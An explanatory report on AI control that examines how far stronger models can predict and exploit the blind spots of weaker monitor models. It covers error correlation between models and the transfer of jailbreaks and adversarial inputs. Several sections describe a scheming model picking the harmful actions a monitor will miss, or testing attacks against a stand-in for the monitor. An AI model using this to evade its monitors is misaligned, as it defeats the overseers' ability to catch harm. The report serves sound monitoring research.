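# How well stronger AI models can find the blind spots of weaker monitoring models

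## What is a weaker monitor, and what is a blind spot?

A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's output or actions and scores how suspicious they are. Developers use monitors mainly on AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will do only what its users intended, so developers have a second model watch it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, calls monitors "a core approach" to stopping an agent before it causes harm.

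A monitor is often weaker than the model it watches, and like any monitor, it will miss some harmful actions. A monitor that misses one in ten still catches the other nine if the stronger model cannot predict which ones will get through. But a stronger model that can predict this could take only the harmful actions that the monitor will miss, and the monitor may then catch very little of the harm. The case for supervising strong models with weak ones (weak-to-strong oversight) therefore depends partly on how well a stronger model can find a weaker model's blind spots, which are the sets of harmful or wrong inputs that the weaker model lets through.

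### Why developers use weaker monitors

Developers use weaker monitors mainly because they are easier to trust. Suppose a developer fears that its newest model is scheming, that is, secretly working towards a goal nobody gave it. A second copy of that model may have the same goal and approve whatever the first copy does. An older or smaller model is a safer choice because it may lack the ability to carry out such a plan. Researchers call this a trusted model. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) note in *Back to Basics* that nearly all current schemes for getting safe work out of a possibly untrustworthy agent rely on a weaker, trusted monitor, so the safety of each scheme depends largely on how good its monitor is.

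Trust and skill are different properties of a monitor, and the usual way of getting a trusted monitor sacrifices some skill. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes letting outside evaluators test developers' safety claims from inside the company. It lists as separate claims that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control and that the monitors are themselves trusted. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. AISI's research priorities include tests of how likely a model is to scheme and monitors with "narrow capability profiles", which would be good at spotting security flaws, for example, without being good at everything else.

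Cost and speed matter too. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and having the developer's largest model reason at length about each one would be expensive and make users wait. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that lets read-only actions and edits inside the user's project go ahead unchecked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, checks the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

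The monitor in that system replaces a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake, but the gap is large enough to explain why a developer would accept an imperfect monitor.

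Some monitors are at least as capable as the models they watch. AISI describes one frontier agent monitoring another as typical, and monika_j and Hobbhahn say that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. A developer who does this gets a more capable monitor but has a somewhat weaker case for trusting it. The capability gap also tends to return, because whenever a developer trains a model better than all its others, its existing monitors are weaker than the new model.

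### From a score to a human reviewer

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides a monitor into three parts: what it receives from the agent's record, how often it checks, and the function that turns what it receives into a suspicion score. The paper's tests use scores from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs of the monitor because a language model can score the same text differently each time. If the score reaches a threshold set by the developer, the monitor flags the input, which triggers an automatic block, a human review or both.

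Developers choose what the monitor sees, and showing it more does not always help. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results its tools return, leaving the user's messages and the agent's actions. The company reasons that an agent's explanation of why an action is fine could persuade the monitor to agree. Its tests supported this to some extent, since the monitor did worse on dangerous actions when it also had the removed text. Without that text, though, the monitor sometimes cannot check where the agent got a detail from.

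Human time fixes the threshold. People can read only so many flagged cases, so the developer decides what share of harmless inputs it can afford to flag and then looks for the monitor that catches the most harm within that budget. Ben-Levi and colleagues write the problem in this form, with s for the score, q for the threshold and α for the budget:

maximise P(s > q | harmful), subject to P(s > q | harmless) ≤ α

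They set α at 5%, and Pramod and colleagues set it at 10%. Those are generous figures for research. Tarre reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of monitored agent runs at OpenAI, which is at most about one run in ten thousand.

Anthropic's monitor acts before the agent's command runs. Much of the monitoring inside AI companies happens after the work is finished, when a monitor reads the record and flags cases for a person to review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, points out that a case flagged at the start of this process may never be read, because later filters can discard it. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm, because nobody can take back leaked data.

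### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A miss is a harmful input that the monitor does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless input that it flags. The counts below are invented.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 900 (catches) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless inputs | 1,000 (false alarms) | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The miss rate here is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Reviewers would find real harm in 900 of the 1,900 cases that reach them. Harm is much rarer in real use. If ten inputs in a million were harmful, the same monitor would catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would read more than a thousand harmless cases for each harmful one. Developers therefore push false-alarm rates very low and accept misses to do it.

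Anthropic's two passes show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' ordinary work, and it missed 6.6% of actions in a set of real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The set of real cases held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine actions, and the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. Changes in this direction are expected because the slower pass can only clear actions that the quick pass has flagged. It removes a false alarm when it clears a harmless action and adds a miss when it wrongly clears a harmful one, but it can't catch anything the quick pass missed.

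A miss rate describes performance at one threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two monitors with the same AUROC can fail in very different ways. For example, a patchy monitor might score half of all harmful inputs above every harmless one but be unable to distinguish the other half from harmless inputs. A vague monitor might spread its scores for harmful inputs evenly across the top half of the range of harmless scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the patchy monitor catches just over half of the harmful inputs and the vague one catches 2%. However, the patchy monitor has a blind spot that no usable threshold would remove, and a model that could find it would rarely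 be caught.

Papers on judges and papers on monitors use "false positive" differently. A judge is a model that accepts or rejects answers, often to supply the reward when a developer trains another model. For a judge, a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, while for a monitor it is a harmless input that it flags. A low false-positive rate therefore means that a judge accepts few wrong answers, but for a monitor it means only that few harmless inputs are flagged. This report calls the judge's error a "false acceptance" and the monitor's a "false alarm".

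### When a blind spot matters

Some misses are random, and running the monitor again would produce a score above the threshold. Nobody can plan around these, but other misses follow a pattern. Anthropic found that in most of its monitor's misses, the monitor had detected the danger (a deletion, for instance) but wrongly classified it as approved by the user, because something in the session looked like permission but did not cover the action. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

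Ben-Levi and colleagues used another AI model to sort 1,200 failures by six weak monitors. In 621, the monitor missed the harmful action entirely. In 34, it found only part of a harmful plan spread over several steps. In 273, it described the harm correctly but accepted an innocent explanation, much as Anthropic's monitor did, and in 272 it identified the harm but gave it too low a score. In nearly half of these failures, then, the monitor identified the harm and still reached the wrong verdict, so a blind spot is not always a failure to understand.

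A blind spot can undermine oversight only if three conditions hold. It has to exist, the stronger model has to be able to locate it by predicting better than chance which harmful inputs the monitor will miss, and the stronger model has to be able to produce such an input that still serves its purpose. The third condition fails, for example, if a monitor misses all harmful code in an obscure programming language but the agent's whole task is in Python.

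Evidence for one of the three conditions is often mistaken for evidence of all three. A test in which a monitor misses a fifth of harmful actions shows that it has blind spots, but doesn't show whether any model could have predicted which actions it would miss. A model that correctly sorts a prepared list into likely misses and likely catches has located a blind spot, but it may still be unable to write a new input that falls in that blind spot and does what the model needs. Any monitor in use today almost certainly has blind spots, so the disagreement is over the other two conditions.

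Information about a blind spot can reach the stronger model by three routes:

- Likeness. If two models learned from similar data by similar methods, they may go wrong on the same inputs. What the stronger model finds hard is then a clue to what the weaker one will miss, and a failure found on one model may carry over to the other.
- Prediction. The stronger model may forecast the monitor's verdict from general knowledge of how such models behave, without ever having seen that monitor at work. How good these forecasts are is something researchers can measure directly.
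- Feedback. The stronger model may learn from the monitor's actual verdicts, either during a task or over a long course of training.

A stronger model can find blind spots through feedback without reasoning about the monitor at all. When a judge supplies the reward in training, the training process strengthens whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, so the model can come to exploit a blind spot that it could not describe. Developers can also control feedback more easily than the other routes. Anthropic's system tells the agent when it has blocked an action and why, which helps an honest agent find a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user. Monitoring after the fact gives the agent no verdict while it works, but it lets the harmful action happen first.

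### What an average miss rate hides

The invented monitor in the table misses 100 of 1,000 harmful inputs, so an input drawn at random from the thousand gets through 10% of the time. Suppose the stronger model marks in advance the inputs it predicts the monitor will miss, and that it marks 50 of the 100 misses and 90 of the 900 catches. It has overlooked half of the blind spot, and most of its marks are wrong, but the monitor still misses 50 of the 140 marked inputs, or about 36%. If the model acted only on marked inputs, the monitor's miss rate would be more than three times the published average.

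A loose predictor marks 60 of the misses and 450 of the catches. It finds more of the blind spot than the stricter predictor did, but only 60 of the 510 inputs it marks are misses. That is about 12%, hardly better than picking at random. These numbers are made up for illustration.

The two predictors differ in the share of misses they mark divided by the share of catches they mark. By Bayes' rule, marking an input multiplies the odds that it is a miss by this ratio. The odds start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The choosy predictor's ratio is 50% over 10%, or 5, which raises the odds to 5 to 9. The loose predictor's ratio is 60% over 50%, or 1.2, which raises them only to 1.2 to 9. Neither a predictor's overall accuracy nor the share of the blind spot it finds is therefore the right thing to measure. A model that needs only one harmful action to succeed could overlook nearly all of the blind spot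 and still be dangerous if it was almost always right about the few inputs it did mark.

A better monitor helps, but selecting inputs with a predictor reduces the benefit. If the monitor missed only 1% of harmful inputs, a predictor with a ratio of 5 would raise the miss rate among the selected inputs to nearly 5%. Harm that takes several steps is harder to get past the monitor. If three actions must all pass and the monitor's misses are independent, a 10% miss rate lets the whole sequence through once in a thousand tries, and a 36% rate lets it through about once in twenty-two. Assuming independence favors the monitor, though, because three actions chosen to fit the same pattern will probably pass or fail together, which brings the chance for the sequence closer to the chance for a single action.

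The starting average is also unreliable because it depends on which harmful inputs the tester used. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the testers had generated them. Anthropic reports a 7% miss rate on deliberately difficult test cases and warns readers not to take it for the rate on real traffic. Tests that make a monitor look better than it is are more worrying. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate safety, because no list of harms is complete and a real adversary can try things the testers didn't think of. GovAI makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's published evidence that its monitor flagged every case employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only the obvious cases, a monitor could pass that test and still miss most of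 the subtle ones.

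## Do stronger and weaker models make the same mistakes?

A stronger model's own difficulties reveal more about a weaker monitor when the two models' mistakes overlap more. Suppose the monitor accepts a false claim as true. If the stronger model also accepts it, neither model flags it, and the error gets through unintentionally. If the stronger model recognizes that the claim is false, it can notice the monitor's mistake, and a deceptive model could exploit it. For a monitor with a given error rate, more overlap means it catches fewer of the stronger model's unintentional mistakes but also makes fewer mistakes that the stronger model could exploit.

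Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap in 15 models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The paper defines a false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. Its rate is

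FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors, and it comes straight from the definition of correlation: ρ times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1−p)) for a yes-or-no event.

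### Errors that only the monitor makes

Suppose a monitor accepts 10% of false claims and a stronger model accepts 5%, both invented rates. Suppose also that their errors correlate at 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' yes-or-no answers. If the errors were independent, both models would accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. The correlation adds 0.25 × 0.300 × 0.218, or 1.6%. In total, about 2.1% of false claims get past both models, and about 7.9% get past only the monitor. Gorbett and colleagues use the formula to measure shared error. Treating the 7.9% as errors that a stronger model could notice is an inference from their work.

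| Overlap of errors | Both models accept | Only the monitor accepts | Only the stronger model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.25) | 2.1% | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Maximum (ρ ≈ 0.69) | 5% | 5% | 0% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the stronger model rejects 79% of the false claims that the monitor accepts. Even if their errors overlap as much as possible, it rejects half of them. The share of false claims that only the monitor accepts is at least the monitor's error rate minus the stronger model's, so a less accurate monitor always makes some mistakes that the stronger model does not.

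However, a stronger model can be right where the monitor is wrong without knowing that the monitor is wrong. In the example, the stronger model correctly rejects 95 of every 100 false claims, and the monitor accepts 7.9 of those 95, or 8.3%. A model that picked at random among the claims it knew to be false would therefore get past the monitor 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than the 10% for a model that picked at random among all false claims. Knowing the truth doesn't by itself help the stronger model find the blind spot, because it also needs some sign of which false claims the monitor will accept.

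The stronger model's own difficulty with a claim might be a sign that the monitor will misjudge it. Of the false claims that fool the stronger model, the monitor accepts 43%, more than four times its usual rate. The stronger model can't pick these out, because it accepts them as true, but it might be able to identify claims that nearly fooled it. Gorbett and colleagues found some evidence that low confidence can reveal shared errors. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers, to judge whether claims were true. Among claims that both models' probes accepted, the ones accepted with less confidence were more often false. Ranking claims by the confidence of the less confident probe gave an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, and the better probe alone did slightly better. One model's low confidence can therefore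 help locate errors that two models share. But the researchers measured that confidence from outside the model, with probes trained on labelled claims, and did not test whether a model could use it to predict another model's verdict.

### How much do mistakes overlap?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard whose data covered 71 models answering four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These results show that when two models miss the same question, they tend to make the same mistake. The measure only covers questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't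 show how often both are wrong.

More accurate models shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for whether both models came from the same company. Their HELM regression also gives a rough estimate for pairs of unequal accuracy. When two models from different companies both err, they would share a wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The figure would be about 58% if one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, and about 52% if both are weak. If this extrapolation holds, errors become more alike mainly among strong models, and a strong model shares fewer mistakes with a weak monitor than with another strong model.

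Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA corrects for chance agreement because accurate models often agree simply by being right. For example, if two independent models each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agreed on 91%, their CAPA would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A CAPA of zero means two models agree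 no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This is worrying for a developer who hopes that one frontier model will catch another's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about a frontier model and a much smaller monitor, because the study did not compare models from different bands.

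Later studies also find large overlaps in models' errors, but they don't track how the overlap changes with capability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models estimating quantities correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Faulty answer keys can create such overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that every model answers with D, although the key lists B as correct. Faulty keys explain little of the overlap among the small models, though, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed their shared error by only about 5%.

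### Shared habits or hard questions?

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how to interpret the results of the Goel and Kim studies. Garg also worked on the Kim study. Two models that pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict, even if nothing else connects them. Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed leaderboard data with a baseline that accounted for each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

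This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the method infers each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the method records the questions in it as hard and doesn't count the failures as shared error. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost uncorrelated, but the correlation returned when they added other companies' models. They also prove that any pattern of agreement is consistent with independence if the baseline is flexible enough. They conclude that the HELM data can't show whether the models are independent, while the more varied Hugging Face data show some shared error that is related to where the models came from.

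Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question. On the main dataset, this disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy that a panel of judges lost because its members' errors were not independent. The two results are compatible, since the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones people disagree about.

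A false claim that fools both models gets through whether the cause is a shared habit or a hard question, so the dispute over causes does not change how much error they share. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Training a monitor differently could remove a shared habit, but might do little for questions that are hard for every model. Difficulty would also be more useful to a stronger model trying to predict the monitor's errors, because it could use the questions it finds hard as a guide.

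### Does a different model family help?

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by taking the monitor from a different model family, usually another company's. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between errors but hardly changed false agreement:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
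| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered false agreement by only about one percentage point because it removed only part of the correlation between the models' errors. In the formula, correlation accounts for about half of false agreement, and the rest is the chance overlap p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy. Mixed pairs were also less accurate on average, because two of the five families contained a single, less accurate model that could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those families, the accuracy gap disappeared, but mixing still lowered false agreement by only 0.9 points with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring it for a particular pair than by checking who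 made the models.

Reading probes instead of answers helped for the same reason. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, false agreement was 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in the false agreement expected by chance, from 9.3% to 5.4%, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

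Other studies also find that family matters little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. How models produce their answers may be a better guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Better compression is a sign that the texts share structure. Across 38 models, pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning.

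If both error rates stay the same, a real gain in diversity lowers the correlation and moves errors from the first column of the worked example to the other two. The monitor then catches more of the stronger model's honest mistakes, but it makes as many mistakes of its own as before, and the stronger model is right about more of them. A developer worried about honest mistakes should welcome that trade, but for one worried about deliberate deception, a more accurate monitor is a safer goal than a merely different one.

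### How many opinions does a panel contain?

Correlated errors also limit what several judges can add. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. On the same kinds of task, ten human annotators were worth roughly four to six independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the judges'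 errors remained correlated on sentences where people mostly agreed.

Pairwise correlations can understate how often larger groups of models all fail together. Chen proves that they do not determine this rate for three or more models. In his tests, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. When he gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions without answer options, they all failed the same ten. With options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model, presumably because some model usually guessed right. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

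In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on the same wrong answer to six of 198 science questions, and four of the six were genuine shared errors. In one, every model followed convention and gave the energy needed to form a compound per mole, when the expected answer was per gram. Another judge with the same habits from training would probably have agreed with them.

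### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but developers often don't know this in real use. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution called the consistency floor. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two must be true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody has checked which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The proportion of pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for their false agreement.

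Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, they accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the paper calls a flip. Without an answer key, a flip looks the same as a correct verdict.

The floor caught between 71% and 98% of false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, but much of this came from models that answered yes to nearly everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%, because probes trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradict themselves, so most of their shared errors are flips. The method detects less as models become better and more consistent. It also needs a clear opposite for every input, and it isn't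 obvious what the opposite of an agent's action would be.

### What a weaker model still catches

A weaker monitor can help by catching the errors that only the stronger model makes, which are in the last column of the worked example. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement between two probes exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes. The models in their study judged fixed claims without reasoning first, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that the other has written.

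Goel and colleagues studied how complementary knowledge, meaning what one model knows and another doesn't, affects weak-to-strong training. In this kind of training, a small model labels the data that a larger one learns from. They used supervisors of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion on 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained an average of 7.4 percentage points from the small models' labels. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between the similarity of the mistakes and the students' gain was −0.85, and it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

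One explanation for such gains is that the labels only bring out abilities the larger student model already has. To test this, Goel and colleagues also trained students on correct answers, which added 11.2 points. These students still got some questions wrong that the small supervisor got right. Students trained only on the supervisor's labels scored 42% on those questions, so they had learned something from it that training on correct answers had not brought out. If the students trained on correct answers had also got all of those questions right, their gain would have been 14.1 points. These figures imply that the supervisor was right on about a fifth of the questions those students got wrong. However, the supervisor had already been fine-tuned for each task and was more accurate than the untrained student, so it was weaker mainly in the sense of being smaller.

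A weaker judge can also make the opposite error and reject correct work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. They overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A weak judge watching a strong model may therefore raise many false alarms on correct work while still passing the errors they share.

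## Does an input that fools one model also fool another?

The errors in the previous section arose on ordinary questions, but a model trying to get past a monitor could also construct inputs that cause errors. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. It transfers if it also fools a model that wasn't used to make it. If adversarial examples transfer well, a monitored model doesn't need access to its monitor. It could look for inputs that fool a stand-in, such as a public model or a copy of itself, and expect many of them to fool the monitor too.

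### From image classifiers to chat models

Adversarial examples first drew attention in the mid-2010s, when Szegedy, Goodfellow and others showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and that the altered image often fooled other classifiers too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) summarise later explanations for this transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. One, from 2019, is that different models learn the same fragile patterns from their data, so an input that disrupts a pattern fools every model that relies on it.

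Researchers returned to this question in 2023 with language models. Most of the work since then concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained chat model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues used an automated search on open models to produce jailbreaks that also worked on commercial ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these jailbreaks had success rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

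Transfer was less consistent in later studies. In 2024, two groups found that images that jailbroke one vision-language model (a model that reads both pictures and text) almost never worked on another, so any explanation of transfer must also account for failures.

### Changes to inputs and changes to representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack carries over to other models depends on whether it changes the input, which is the text or pixels any model would receive, or a representation, which is the numbers one model computes from that input. Models that learned from similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same input, so an altered input often misleads several of them. But they may encode that input in different ways, so an alteration aimed at one model's internal numbers usually has little effect on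 another.

Their mathematical model has two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second mixes those numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any altered input does the same harm to both. But adding the same change δ to each network's representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are usually different.

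The same change to two networks' internal representations can alter one network's output but not the other's, even when both store the same numbers. Suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so it outputs 3. The second stores those numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), with weights (0, 1), and also outputs 3. Subtracting 2 from the first number in each representation lowers the first network's output to 1 but leaves the second's at 3, because the second network's weight for that position is 0.

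If Q is a random rotation, the change that does the most harm to the first network pushes the second network's output the wrong way half the time. The average size of its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of values in the representation. For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, that is 1.2%.

If two models compute the same function, any input that fools one must also fool the other. Real models are only similar to each other, and a strong model may not be very similar to a weak monitor, so experiments are needed to measure how often inputs altered to fool one also fool the other.

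Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on three kinds of model:

- Image classifiers. They trained ten copies of one network from different random starting points. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the original, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers rarely transferred, except occasionally at the first layer, where the copies had diverged least.
- Language models. They trained sequences of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. These mostly failed on other models, though they also worked erratically on the models they came from. For the contrasting claim that altered text does transfer, the paper relies on the 2023 work and did not repeat it.
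- Vision-language models. They optimised jailbreak text on two models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher when the models shared a language component. Gupta and colleagues think images fail to transfer because each model converts them into its own internal code, so an altered image acts like an altered representation.

Changes to internal representations transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The versions' representations were nearly parallel, with cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

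A monitored model normally reaches its monitor through text and actions, which are the monitor's input. The account therefore offers developers little reassurance, because it implies that attacks through this input can transfer between models. It also suggests that the best stand-in for a monitor is a model closely related to it. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this with evidence that a public base model's internal activity predicts which jailbreaks will work on an unseen model fine-tuned from it. Many developers could build a monitor by fine-tuning an open model, and anyone who knew which one would have a good stand-in.

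### Do similar models share more failures?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the link between model similarity and jailbreak transfer on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and each model answered each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times. For every pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on the other, using AUROC averaged over both directions.

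They measured similarity on 10,000 ordinary instructions, so that the models' handling of harmful requests would not affect it. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

Two models that agreed on 60 of every 100 neighbours would share 60 of 140 distinct links, a similarity of 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare.

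No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer. Transfer between dissimilar models varied widely, so a developer can't assume that an unusual monitor is safe. The relation between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also deliberately raised similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and in all three pairs tested, jailbreaks from the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that similarity increases transfer, although imitation may make models alike in ways the measure does not capture. It is also a reason to be cautious about monitors trained on the monitored model's outputs, a common and cheap way to produce a small model.

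Even models that learned from the same data can fail on different inputs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with one billion parameters each. Some pairs shared a pretraining run, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and differed only in the order of their later training examples. Other pairs came from separate pretraining runs, on either the same data or different data. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and called a failure reliable if it happened at least nine times in ten.

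| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable failures that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.98 | 75% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.81 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.78 | 59% |

A copy or close relative of the monitor is an excellent stand-in, and a model from a separate run is a worse one, even if it was trained on the same data. But 59% is still a high rate of carry-over for models that share neither a training run nor data. Much of it reflects the prompts themselves, since some jailbreaks work on nearly every model and the plainest requests work on almost none. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each jailbreak template and the average difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between models from one run and models from separate runs on the same data then grew from 0.21 to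 0.53. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the remaining correlation between separate runs was at most about 0.48.

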